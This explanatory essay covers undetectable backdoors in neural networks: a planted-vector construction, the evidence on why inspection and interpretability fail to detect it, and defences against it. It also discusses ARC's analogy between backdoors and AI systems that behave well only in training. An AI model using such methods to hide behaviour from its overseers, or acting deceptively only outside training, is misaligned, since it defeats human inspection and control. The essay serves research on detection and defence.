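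α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖

Third, the inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Each constraint has precedents. Random compressing matrices have been a standard tool since William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that such projections roughly preserve the distances between points chosen in advance. Some researchers also limit stretching to make networks more robust. Together, though, the constraints exclude most networks in use. Ordinary ReLU units violate the second constraint because they turn every negative number into zero, so Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa use "leaky" units that multiply negative numbers by 0.01 instead. A classifier with ten possible answers usually violates it too, because it has to compress its data again in a later layer.

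### The planted vector

The key is a list z of n signs, each +1 or −1. A dishonest firm picks z at random and then draws A from the Gaussian matrices for which every entry of Az is almost zero. Any input x then collides with x + z. Because A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the first layer's output barely changes, and the later layers can magnify the difference by a factor of at most β. With an honest matrix, adding a random list of signs would typically move the first layer's output by about √(nm).

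One z therefore works for every input, but it gives limited control. The two inputs always differ by the same pattern of signs or a multiple of it, which looks like noise in an image. The holder cannot use the key to make a picture of a boot collide with a particular picture of a shirt.

Theorem 7 of the paper concerns any efficient training algorithm that produces networks of this kind. A firm can modify the algorithm so that it also returns a key, with two guarantees:

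distance(honest, backdoored) = Õ(√(m/n))

strength = Ω̃(2^(n/m) / (D√(nm)))

The distance is the total variation distance. The strength is the smallest gap between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with any pair of inputs, divided by the largest gap that the key holder gets from x and x + z. D is β/α, the distortion of the later layers. Õ means "at most of this order" and Ω̃ means "at least of this order", both ignoring smaller factors such as logarithms.

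Suppose the first layer compresses a million numbers into a thousand. The distance is on the order of 0.03, while 2^(n/m) is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Ten layers of leaky units could each multiply the distortion by 100, for a total factor of 10²⁰. √(nm) is about 30,000. The key holder's advantage is still a number with more than 250 digits.

### Why honest networks contain the same pattern

A list of signs z is a solution of A if every entry of Az lies within κ√n of zero, where κ is a small number. In an honest matrix, each entry of Az is Gaussian with standard deviation √n, so it falls in that range with probability about 0.8κ. There are m entries and 2ⁿ lists of signs, so the average number of solutions is about 2ⁿ(0.8κ)^m. In the example with a million inputs, setting κ to 2.5 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ gives an average of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ solutions per honest matrix, even though any one list of signs is almost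 certain to fail.

The planting procedure still differs slightly from an honest draw. It picks a solution first and a matrix to fit it second, so a matrix with twice as many solutions has twice as many ways to come up. If N(A) is the number of solutions of A, then

planted density of A = honest density of A × N(A) / (average of N)

Suppose half of all honest matrices had 90 solutions and the other half had 110. Planting would produce a matrix from the second half 55 per cent of the time instead of 50, so the total variation distance would be 0.05. In general, the distance is at most half the relative standard deviation of N, the number of solutions. The main part of the proof shows that this deviation is small, of order √(m/n) up to logarithmic factors.

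Some cryptographic functions built from exact algebra have the same number of solutions in every instance, which makes the planted and honest distributions identical. This isn't true of matrices of real numbers. Whether one list of signs is a solution is slightly correlated with whether another is, and these correlations make the number of solutions, N, vary. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa were somewhat surprised to find that most of the variation comes from pairs of lists that are almost perpendicular, because there are so many such pairs.

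*Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) studies a related model in which m grows in proportion to n and every matrix entry is +1 or −1. N divided by its average keeps fluctuating however large the matrix becomes, so the distance between planted and honest matrices does not shrink to zero. But as long as m/n stays below the threshold at which solutions disappear, any event whose probability tends to zero for honest matrices also has probability tending to zero for planted ones, and vice versa, so no test can reliably separate the two, however long it runs.

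A distance of order √(m/n), like the examiner's advantage against the ReLU backdoor, is not negligible, so "statistically" in the paper's title has a weaker meaning than is usual in cryptography. The examiner can achieve an advantage of this size simply by squaring every entry of A and adding up the results. An honest matrix gives about mn on average. A planted one gives about m less, because each row has almost no component in the direction of z. With a million inputs and m = 1,000, the average falls from 1,000,000,000 to 999,999,000, while the standard deviation is about 45,000. If a model were equally likely to be honest or backdoored, an examiner using this test on it would be right about 50.4 per cent of the time. The proof shows that unlimited computing power could improve on the test's advantage by at most a logarithmic factor.

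However, small advantages add up across many models. If the same firm planted a fresh key in each of 20,000 models of this size, the average of the sums would be about three standard deviations too low, and an examiner with access to all the models would have good reason to be suspicious.

### Why outsiders cannot find a collision

If the whole network gives nearly the same output for two inputs, the lower bound α implies that the first layer does too. An outsider who wants a collision therefore has to find two inputs whose difference A maps almost to zero. This would be easy without the third constraint, because one can use simple linear algebra to find vectors that a compressing matrix maps exactly to zero. But those vectors usually have fractional entries, and once they are rounded to whole numbers, A no longer maps them close to zero.

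The case m = 1 shows how hard it can be to find a collision that certainly exists. Suppose the first layer is a list of 100 Gaussian numbers, and each input selects some of them to add up. There are 2¹⁰⁰ selections, or about 10³⁰, but their sums typically all lie in a range about 80 wide. By the pigeonhole principle, two selections must then have sums within 10⁻²⁸ of each other, but this argument doesn't identify them.

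A closely related problem is to split the list into two groups with nearly equal sums. The best known efficient method, devised by Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp, repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. For n numbers, it leaves an imbalance of about 2 to the power of −c(log n)², for some constant c, although splits with an imbalance of about 2⁻ⁿ exist. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, proved that efficient algorithms cannot do much better if certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

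They proved a similar gap for matrices with more rows. Solutions exist with κ around 2^(−n/m), but efficient algorithms reach only about √(m/n). If n is 100 times m, those values are about 10⁻³⁰ and 0.1.

Their proof turns a solver for random matrices into a method for finding shorter vectors in any lattice, even the hardest. The method samples points from a Gaussian so wide that their positions within the lattice's repeating cell are almost uniform, then passes those positions to the solver as a random matrix. The solver returns signs that make the positions nearly cancel when added. Adding the original points with the same signs, with a small correction, gives a lattice vector shorter than the ones the method started with.

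In *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) considered solutions with whole-number entries between −B and B. They concluded that the wider range helps an efficient solver by a factor of only about B. The lattice proof does not rule out every improvement on the best algorithm, so for the remaining gap they rely on evidence against particular families of algorithms, such as those that read the matrix one column at a time.

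All of these hardness results concern honest matrices, but the outsider may be facing a planted one. The results extend to planted matrices because the two distributions are close. If an algorithm finds collisions in planted models with probability p, it must find them in honest models with probability roughly p² or more. For example, a success rate of one in a thousand on planted models implies a rate of at least about one in a million on honest ones. The square of a non-negligible probability is also non-negligible, so such an algorithm would contradict the hardness results.

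### What the experiments tested

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa built a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 grey images of clothing. The network produces embeddings, which are lists of numbers meant to be close together for similar images. Its first layer compresses each image's 784 pixel values to 256 numbers. A simple linear classifier using the embeddings identified the type of clothing with about 89 per cent accuracy, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models. Accuracy fell to about 86.5 per cent when they made the images greyer to keep every pixel in range after adding a scaled-up key. In their illustration, a picture of an ankle boot and its altered version have embeddings much closer together than those of two ordinary pictures of ankle boots.

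A separate test on a single layer with n = 100 compared the planted vector with the best vectors that three algorithms could find. The table gives the size of Az, so lower is better.

| m | Planted vector | Shortest column | Signs chosen column by column | Rounded exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

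The planted vector beats the best competitor by a factor of about 200 million to 400 million. But the paper acknowledges that these settings lie outside the range in which the theorem guarantees statistical closeness. The experiment used a κ of about 10⁻⁹, whereas the theorem needs one near 2⁻¹⁰, or 0.001, when m = 10. An honest matrix of that size has on average about 10⁻⁶¹ solutions as good as the planted one, so a search with unlimited computing power would reveal the planted vector, just as it would reveal the Fourier backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa think it plausible that no efficient test can separate the two kinds of model at these settings, but they leave the question open. The proof that outsiders cannot find collisions also does not apply at these settings, because it relies on the distributions being close.

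The Fashion-MNIST network is also too small for the theorem to be useful. With m = 256 and n = 784, 2^(n/m) is only about 8, and √(m/n) is about 0.6. But the demonstration shows that a network can satisfy the three constraints and still learn something useful.

An efficient search can even find the planted vector if it is made extremely good. The LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding short lattice vectors, is guaranteed to recover the planted vector once κ is small enough. In tests with n up to 50 and n = (10/3)m, it failed as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3), which is 10⁻⁵ for the largest of these matrices. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa expect rounding errors to make it fail on larger ones. They also ran a standard test of whether the rows of a planted matrix looked Gaussian, and it found no problem. This is weak evidence of concealment, because the test measures only the overall spread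 of numbers in a row, which planting hardly affects.

### Function, history and possession of a key

In the range where the theorem does guarantee closeness, two firms could deliver byte-for-byte identical networks even though one drew its first layer honestly and the other planted z. This is astronomically unlikely, but it illustrates the difference between three facts that people tend to conflate when they call a model "backdoored": what the function does, how the firm made the model, and whether anyone holds a key.

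The weights determine what the function does. The two files have exactly the same solutions, so adding z produces collisions in both. Someone with unlimited computing power could list every solution.

The weights contain little evidence of whether the firm chose z before it drew A. By the density formula, the only relevant evidence in them is the number of solutions. An examiner who began with even odds and counted 10 per cent more solutions than average should raise the probability of planting to about 52 per cent, and no further computation on the weights would change that figure. Even if the firm confessed to planting a vector, the examiner could not tell which solution it was, because each is equally likely to be the planted one.

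Better evidence of how a model was made has to come from outside the finished model. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a signed record that commits the trainer to the data used at each step and to the weights before and after it. A verifier replays randomly chosen steps. On a language model with two billion parameters, keeping the record slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19. Yet Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's backdoor enters when the firm draws the first layer, before training begins, so a perfect record of training would not reveal it. In Liu and Sharma's protocol, the verifier supplies the starting weights, which would keep the firm from choosing z in advance if the verifier drew those weights honestly.

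Whether anyone has a key depends on what people have stored. The firm can sell z, lose it to a thief or delete it without changing a byte of the network. If the firm deletes the only copy, it has still tampered with the model, but nobody has any special power over the model. An honest network's solutions would also work as keys, but under the hardness assumption nobody can find them.

The same three-way distinction came up in cryptography with a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST recommended from 2006 until 2014. Its specification contained two constants, and anyone who knew a certain number relating them could predict the generator's output. Such a number exists for any choice of the constants. Critics worried that the National Security Agency had chosen them so that it would know the number, and nobody could tell whether it had by inspecting the constants.

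In the signature and Fourier constructions, by contrast, planting the backdoor changes the function the model computes, so the weights do contain enough information to tell whether the firm tampered with it.

### Proving who trained a model

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out that an honest trainer could use the same mechanism to prove authorship. The trainer plants z and keeps it secret. If someone later disputes who made the model, the trainer reveals z, and anyone can check it by running the model on two inputs, the all-zero input and z. Nearly equal outputs count as proof, because no efficient impostor could have found such a z from the weights.

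The check shows only that the claimant has a solution, z. To conclude that the claimant trained the model, we must also assume that the problem is hard, which makes it very unlikely that anyone found z after the model was made, and that the trainer kept z secret. Someone who stole a copy of z would also pass the check, as would a supplier who sampled the first layer and sold it to another firm that trained the rest of the model.

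Once revealed, z also can't serve as evidence again, since anyone who has seen it can repeat the proof. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the trainer show that it has a valid z as often as necessary without disclosing it.

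## How does a hidden difference compare with several explanations fitting the same network?

An examiner who cannot find a backdoor in a model has no feasible way to tell whether the model is clean or backdoored, because both descriptions pass every test anyone has run. Researchers who study how neural networks work also end up with incompatible explanations that pass every test so far, sometimes for networks so small that they can try every input and inspect every neuron. A test that would distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one often exists, but nobody can find it. It is unclear whether there is always a test that would decide between rival explanations of a small network.

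These accounts come from a field called mechanistic interpretability. Each explanation combines a simple algorithm that the network supposedly carries out with a map of where in the network each step happens. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's criteria guarantee a single explanation of a given behaviour. Researchers tend to write as if the criteria do, for example when they announce that they have discovered "the circuit" for a task.

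### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks with two inputs and two small hidden layers to compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. These networks are small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations and check each one.

The researchers tested two strategies for explaining how a network computes XOR. In the circuit-first strategy, they looked for a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that still gives the right answers without the rest of the network, and then interpreted each neuron in it as a logic gate. In the algorithm-first strategy, they started with a logical formula for XOR and looked for neurons whose states correspond to the formula's intermediate steps.

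In one XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer, 85 circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. The test of the algorithm-first strategy covered only two formulas, but both fitted, and there were 159 perfect ways of locating one or the other in the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

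Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these toy networks are very different from language models. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large models should explain why.

Some of these explanations may be more compatible than the counts suggest. A network may contain many circuits that could each do the job alone, so finding one that works doesn't rule out the others. Conflicting interpretations of a single neuron are harder to reconcile, and Méloux and colleagues list all of them for one circuit in another XOR network.

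The first neuron in that circuit has its lowest activation when both inputs are 1, a higher one when the inputs differ, and its highest when both are 0. To treat it as a logic gate, an interpreter has to divide these three levels into two groups. With the boundary at −0.003, the neuron means "not both inputs are 1", and with the boundary at 0.321, it means "neither input is 1". The neuron beside it can be read in the same two ways, and some interpretations read the first as "not both" and the second as "neither", while others do the reverse. All of these interpretations give the right answer on all four inputs.

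### Swapping internal states

Researchers can intervene inside the network to choose between such interpretations. They can delete a neuron, force it to take a chosen value, or patch it by replacing its activation in one run with an activation recorded in another. Méloux and colleagues use a version of patching called an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activations of some neurons, then runs it on a base input while holding those neurons at the recorded values. If the algorithm is a good explanation, making the same swap at the corresponding step of the algorithm should change its output in the same way as the network's.

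Suppose the base input is (0, 1), for which XOR is 1, and the source input is (0, 0). The researcher copies the first neuron's activation from the source run into the base run. If this neuron means "not both", it stood for 1 in both runs, so the output should stay at 1. If it means "neither", the swap changes it from 0 to 1, and the rest of that interpretation then predicts an output of 0. The output can't be both 0 and 1, so at least one prediction is false. Both interpretations still meet the circuit-first criteria because those criteria don't include this test.

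The algorithm-first strategy does ask for it. It scores an algorithm by its interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (base–source pairs on which network and algorithm agree) / (all base–source pairs)

With four possible inputs, there are only 16 pairs to check for each step of the algorithm. All 159 perfect matches described above scored 1. In the network with the ambiguous neurons, 4 of the 56 formulas that Méloux and colleagues considered had a perfect match. So interventions eliminate many explanations but can leave more than one.

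A stricter test might reduce the number of explanations that fit the same network. The score checks one step of the algorithm at a time and ignores any neurons that the explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggest returning to causal abstraction, the theory that inspired the score. It requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states. Pîslar and Magliacane (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, say this theory precisely defines when a network implements an algorithm. They note that in practice a single algorithm often fits only partially, so they combine several simple ones. This involves a trade-off between how many inputs the combination explains and how accurately it explains them.

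But causal abstraction matches the network's states to the algorithm's states through a map, and its definition doesn't limit how complicated the map may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm, much as a codebook of unlimited length can decode a text into any message. Most researchers allow only linear maps, because they suspect that networks store information linearly. If they're wrong, they have no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

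Later papers mostly accept the finding and consider how to interpret networks despite it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces a range of failures in the field to non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations satisfy the chosen criteria equally well. It recommends reporting every explanation that fits, instead of an arbitrary one, and choosing questions that would reduce the number that fit.

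*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines a practical case, in which someone submits an explanation as regulatory evidence. It varies seven analytic choices that a reasonable researcher could make either way, and concludes that evidence about circuits is not robust to changes in those choices. In November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed a related difficulty among the field's limits. After researchers find a computation that contributes to a behaviour, they often cannot tell whether it is sufficient or one of several mechanisms working together.

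### Interventions that would expose a backdoor

Suppose an interpretability researcher examines a loan classifier with the signature backdoor, which changes the answer whenever part of the input is a valid digital signature. If each message has one valid 512-bit signature, a random input contains it with probability 2⁻⁵¹², or about 10⁻¹⁵⁴. A circuit without the signature check would therefore give the same answers as the classifier on any sample the researcher could collect, and a search for the smallest accurate circuit would omit the check.

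Interchange interventions on sampled inputs would also miss the backdoor. An application form with 256 yes-or-no entries has 2⁵¹² base–source pairs, so the researcher can try only a tiny fraction of them, and the backdoor affects the result only in pairs that include a trigger. An explanation that leaves out signatures would therefore get a perfect measured score despite being false.

If the researcher had a trigger, finding the backdoor would be easy. Feeding in the trigger would change the classifier's answer, and patching neurons one at a time from the triggered run into an ordinary run would show which ones carry the signal. Even without a trigger, a researcher who knew where the check was could force its output to "valid" and see the classifier's answer change with the bit that the backdoor reads.

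Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over evidence from interventions. Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can activate dormant pathways, which play no part in the network's normal operation, and so give a misleading picture of how it works. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation was still useful for predicting and controlling the network. Forcing a neuron into an unnatural state may also change an honest network's answer, so the researcher has to show that some input could produce that state. This is straightforward for a signature check because every message has a valid signature, even though nobody without the key can compute one.

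The Fourier backdoor has no such component to find, because its key s acts on every hidden unit at once. If a researcher who knows s patches all the hidden activations from the run on x + s into the run on x, the answer reverses. But multiplying all the hidden activations of an honest network by −1 also reverses its answer, so the reversal is not evidence of a backdoor. The researcher can expose the backdoor by intervening on the input instead, adding s to twenty different applications and checking whether all twenty answers reverse. If an ordinary shift reverses each answer independently with probability one half, it has less than one chance in a million of reversing all twenty.

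Without s, more ingenious interventions won't help. Anyone who has the weights can simulate every deletion, patch and edit, so any feasible programme of interventions is an efficient test. If a backdoor is white-box undetectable, the theorem covers all these tests, including techniques nobody has invented yet. A researcher could do better only with information from outside the model, such as a trigger a customer submitted.

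Even a successful intervention with Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's planted vector z would not show that someone had tampered with the model, because untampered models of the same kind also have such vectors.

### Two grammars for the same sentences

The philosopher W. V. Quine discussed a similar problem about people in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). He imagines two systems of English grammar that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one system, and boys at another school learn it from the other. They all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit every boy's speech, but each system guides only the boys who learned it.

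Both grammars fit the speech of native English speakers, who never learned either one. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that one could still be the right one, because speakers follow its rules unconsciously. Quine asked what evidence could show this. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Asking speakers which division is correct wouldn't help, because they understand the question no better than the linguist does. Quine thought the answer would have to involve speakers' other dispositions, such as which rearrangements of a sentence they accept, and he allowed that a clear criterion might convince him.

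A claim that a network implements one XOR formula rather than another resembles Chomsky's claim about unconscious rules. Both formulas fit the outputs, but the researcher says that one of them describes what happens inside. Interchange interventions provide roughly the kind of criterion Quine wanted, because they show responses that the network's ordinary behaviour never reveals. But in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, several formulas sometimes met this criterion.

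Quine distinguished underdetermination from indeterminacy. A scientific theory is underdetermined when a rival theory fits all the possible evidence equally well. Quine thought this happened in physics, but he didn't conclude that there were no facts about the physical world. He did argue that translation is indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact about which of the rival translations is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains the argument with a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since whenever one is present so is the other. If the translator asks follow-up questions, either translation can be made to fit the answers by changing how other words are translated.

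Chomsky objected that this was ordinary underdetermination. In every science several theories fit the data, and nobody infers that tables and trees are unreal, so he saw no reason to treat language differently. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the distinction between underdetermination and the indeterminacy of translation. Even if we choose a theory of nature and treat everything it says about the physical world as settled, the choice between translations is still open. Since Quine believed that any real fact must make some physical difference, he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

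Chomsky did not accept this. According to Hornstein's *Noam Chomsky* (1998), Chomsky argued that Quine had assumed, without evidence, that children learn language mainly by conditioning, starting from a simple innate sense of similarity. If children are born with a rich language faculty, there is much more for a theory of language to be right about. Without Quine's assumption, indeterminacy becomes the familiar problem of underdetermination applied to linguistics. Chomsky later accused critics such as Quine of placing demands on the study of the mind that nobody would place on physics.

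### What the two readings claim

*The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* helps distinguish a hidden difference from several explanations fitting the same network. Two accounts are empirically equivalent if they are compatible with the same possible evidence, and physically equivalent if they are compatible with the same arrangements of the fundamental physical states. If incompatible accounts are empirically but not physically equivalent, the choice between them is merely underdetermined, and there is a fact about which is true. If they are also physically equivalent, the choice is indeterminate.

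For a neural network, the layout and weights can serve as the physical facts, because they determine every activation on every input and the result of every intervention. Some of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted then fall outside the philosophical dispute. The two interpretations of the ambiguous neuron predict different results for the same swap, so they aren't empirically equivalent, and one simple experiment would refute at least one of them.

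The dispute is about explanations that no possible intervention could distinguish. On an epistemic reading, one of them correctly describes how the network computes its answer, but our criteria are too weak to identify it. A follower of Chomsky would add that we should expect this in a young science. On a metaphysical reading, the weights fix all the facts there are, and those facts don't make any one of the explanations the correct one. Researchers can still prefer the simplest or most useful explanation, just as Quine's translator sensibly chooses "rabbit", but they would be wrong to think they had discovered which one the network really uses.

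Chomsky's reply is harder to apply to a small network than to a child. He could suggest that the missing fact lay in a brain whose workings nobody had yet described. In the XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues had every weight and could compute every activation, so anyone who claims there is a further fact has to explain what it is. The most promising candidate is a better theory of implementation, which would specify which maps between networks and algorithms are legitimate. If linear maps are the right ones because of how networks store information, some ties will turn out to have resulted from ignorance. If researchers prefer linear maps only because they are easy to work with, the metaphysical reading becomes more plausible.

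One can also deny that the tied explanations conflict. George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, argues that for Quine, saying a foreign word refers to rabbits just means that a successful translation manual pairs it with "rabbit". On this reading, reference is not a hidden relation between words and things, and several manuals can be successful. Similarly, if "this network implements formula F" means only that some acceptable map matches the network to F, a network can implement several formulas at once, and it would be a mistake to expect a single answer.

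### Which side does a hidden backdoor support?

The honest loan classifier and its Fourier-backdoored counterpart have different weights and compute different functions, so they are not physically equivalent. By Quine's test, there is therefore a fact about which one the bank has received. George notes that Quine was a realist about the hidden workings of nature. He held that a clear hypothesis about them is true or false, even if observation never settles which. The hypothesis that some shift s reverses nearly all of a classifier's answers is as clear as a hypothesis in physics.

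The bank already has the weights, which are enough to decide between the two hypotheses about the classifier. It lacks only a feasible way to use them. The hypotheses are therefore not underdetermined in Quine's sense, since he was concerned with theories that no possible evidence could separate, however much reasoning was applied to that evidence.

The history of a statistically undetectable backdoor comes closer to underdetermination, because the weights alone give almost no evidence of whether the firm planted z. The question still has an answer, because the physical facts as a whole include what the firm did.

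One argument for the metaphysical reading is that if no feasible test can separate two explanations, there is no fact about which is correct. A hidden backdoor refutes this argument, because no feasible test can separate the honest and backdoored accounts of the classifier, yet there is a fact about which is correct.

This gives the epistemic reading little support and barely changes the dispute between Quine and Chomsky, because the stronger argument for the metaphysical reading doesn't rely on the limits of feasible tests. The argument is that rival explanations remain even when all of a network's weights and activations are known. An undiscovered backdoor doesn't rebut this, since finding it would reveal a new fact about what the network does, whereas the rival explanations already agree on everything the network does.

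The possibility of a hidden difference makes it harder to interpret a tie between two explanations of a large language model. If the explanations agree on every intervention researchers can feasibly test, they may differ only in how they describe the same computation, like two grammars that allow the same sentences. But it may also be that one of them fails badly on an input that only the holder of a key can produce. Researchers can rule this out in a network with four possible inputs by trying them all, but a large model has too many inputs for that. If the model has a white-box undetectable backdoor, no feasible amount of further interpretability work will let them distinguish the two cases.

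## Can a backdoor be caught or removed without first being found?

A bank that cannot tell whether its loan classifier has a backdoor may still be able to protect itself. It has to decide whether to trust the classifier's answer on each new application, and it can do that without judging the whole model. The Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* distinguishes static detection, in which a model is examined in advance, from dynamic detection, in which a single input is judged as it arrives. The theorems on white-box undetectable backdoors rule out only static detection.

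An incoming trigger can give the bank information that it could not feasibly extract from the model. With the signature backdoor, only someone who has the signing key can produce a trigger. But anyone who has found the verification key in the weights can check every incoming application for a valid signature and set aside those that have one.

### A game about one input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study dynamic detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. Their motive was an analogy with AI systems that behave well only during training, but the game itself concerns functions that read n bits and answer 0 or 1. Both players know which class of functions is allowed, such as all neural networks of a certain size. A round has four steps:

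1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x′ from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x′ and chooses a backdoored function f′ from the same class. It must disagree with f on x′, but a random input may reveal a disagreement with probability at most ε.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f′ with the trigger. The defender gets the function's full description, can draw more random inputs, and must accept or reject.

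The defender wins if it accepts when given f or rejects when given f′, so random guessing wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could not succeed in general. The attacker could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and choose an input on which they disagree, and the defender would have no way to tell which function was the original. When the trigger is random, the attacker needs a way to alter f at whatever input is drawn.

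The attacker must also commit to f before x′ is drawn. Otherwise, the defender could fail even with unlimited computing power. Take the class of functions that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew x′ could choose an f that answers 1 on x′ and an f′ that answers 1 on some other random input, so that the two disagree on only two inputs. In either case, the defender would receive a function with its single 1 in a random place, together with a random input on which it almost certainly answers 0. Christiano and colleagues, who set the commitment rule to prevent this, describe it as removing an existing backdoor rather than inserting a new one.

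These rules limit what the game can show about the signature and Fourier backdoors. With either backdoor, the key holder makes a trigger by altering an application, so the trigger is chosen rather than drawn at random from ordinary applications.

### Retraining copies and taking a vote

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of functions, which measures its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number d for which there are d inputs on which functions in the class can produce all 2ᵈ possible patterns of answers. For example, rules like "approve every income above a threshold" have VC dimension 1. Moving the threshold can change the decision for any single applicant, but no threshold results in approving the poorer of two applicants and refusing the richer. The functions that output 1 on exactly one input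 also have VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two inputs. For neural networks, ARC puts the VC dimension close to the number of parameters.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence any defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

where Θ(d × ε) stands for a quantity within constant factors of d × ε. The defender can therefore win almost every round exactly when the disagreement rate ε is small compared with 1/d.

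The winning method adapts earlier work by Hanneke and colleagues on poisoned training data. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and trains a new copy on them. It repeats this many times with fresh samples, then runs every copy on the suspicious input. It rejects the input if most copies give a different output from the function it received.

Suppose the class has VC dimension 1,000, f and f′ disagree on one input in a million, and each copy trains on 10,000 samples. The chance that a copy's samples include an input on which they disagree is at most 10,000 × 0.000001, or 1 per cent. So on average, at least 99 per cent of copies learn from data that the original function could also have produced, and the attacker's change hardly affects the vote.

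The bigger problem is ordinary learning error, which can average as much as 1,000/10,000, or 10 per cent. Voting doesn't correct this, because the copies may all be wrong on the same difficult inputs. Larger samples reduce the error but are more likely to include a disagreement. With samples of 200,000, up to 20 per cent of copies may learn from tainted data, but with enough copies this minority will almost never change the result of the vote. Average learning error falls to at most 0.5 per cent. The proof's bound then guarantees that the defender wins about 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for samples of 10,000.

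No method can do much better, because a flexible class lets the attacker hide a change completely. Suppose the distribution is uniform over 1,000 inputs, the class allows every pattern of answers on them, and f answers each at random. Changing the answer on x′ produces another random pattern, so even a defender with unlimited computing power can only guess whether the answer was changed. The disagreement rate is one in 1,000.

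The learning method in the general proof takes exponential time, but if a class has an efficient learning algorithm, the same vote gives an efficient defence.

Defence can also take much less computation than learning. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input, one after another, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When all inputs are equally likely, a tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than one input in 1,000 to a leaf 20 or more tests deep. If two trees disagree on x′, they also disagree on every other input that follows the same paths through both. So if they disagree on fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰, x′ must lie more than 20 tests deep in at least one of them. Since x′ is random, it is very unlikely to lie that deep in the original tree. The defender can therefore run the tree on the suspicious input and reject it if the path is long.

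Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it uses the way the function computes its answer and needs no other inputs. They have few other examples of such defences. Thomas Read found a counterexample to one way of extending the idea to logical formulas, which is to look for gates that receive unusual combinations of signals. Read's backdoored formula differs from a simple one on a single input, yet every gate receives each possible combination of signals on at least an eighth of random inputs.

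### Two circuits that differ at one input

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender limited to efficient methods can lose the same game badly, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Their proof is for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are essentially as expressive as neural networks.

The attack uses a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose answers look like independent coin tosses to anyone without the key. With some of these functions, the key holder can "puncture" the key at a chosen input x′. The punctured key gives the same answers as the original key on every other input, but someone who has only the punctured key cannot efficiently predict the original answer at x′ noticeably better than by guessing.

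One way to build such a function starts with a secret seed and a pseudorandom generator that doubles the seed's length. The output splits into a left seed and a right seed, each of which can be doubled and split again. After 256 rounds, this gives a binary tree with one leaf for each 256-bit input, and the leaf determines the function's answer. Evaluating the function on one input requires computing only one path through the tree. To puncture the key at x′, its holder discards the original seed and keeps only the seed of the neighbouring branch at each step on the way to x′. These 256 seeds are enough to compute every leaf except the one for x′.

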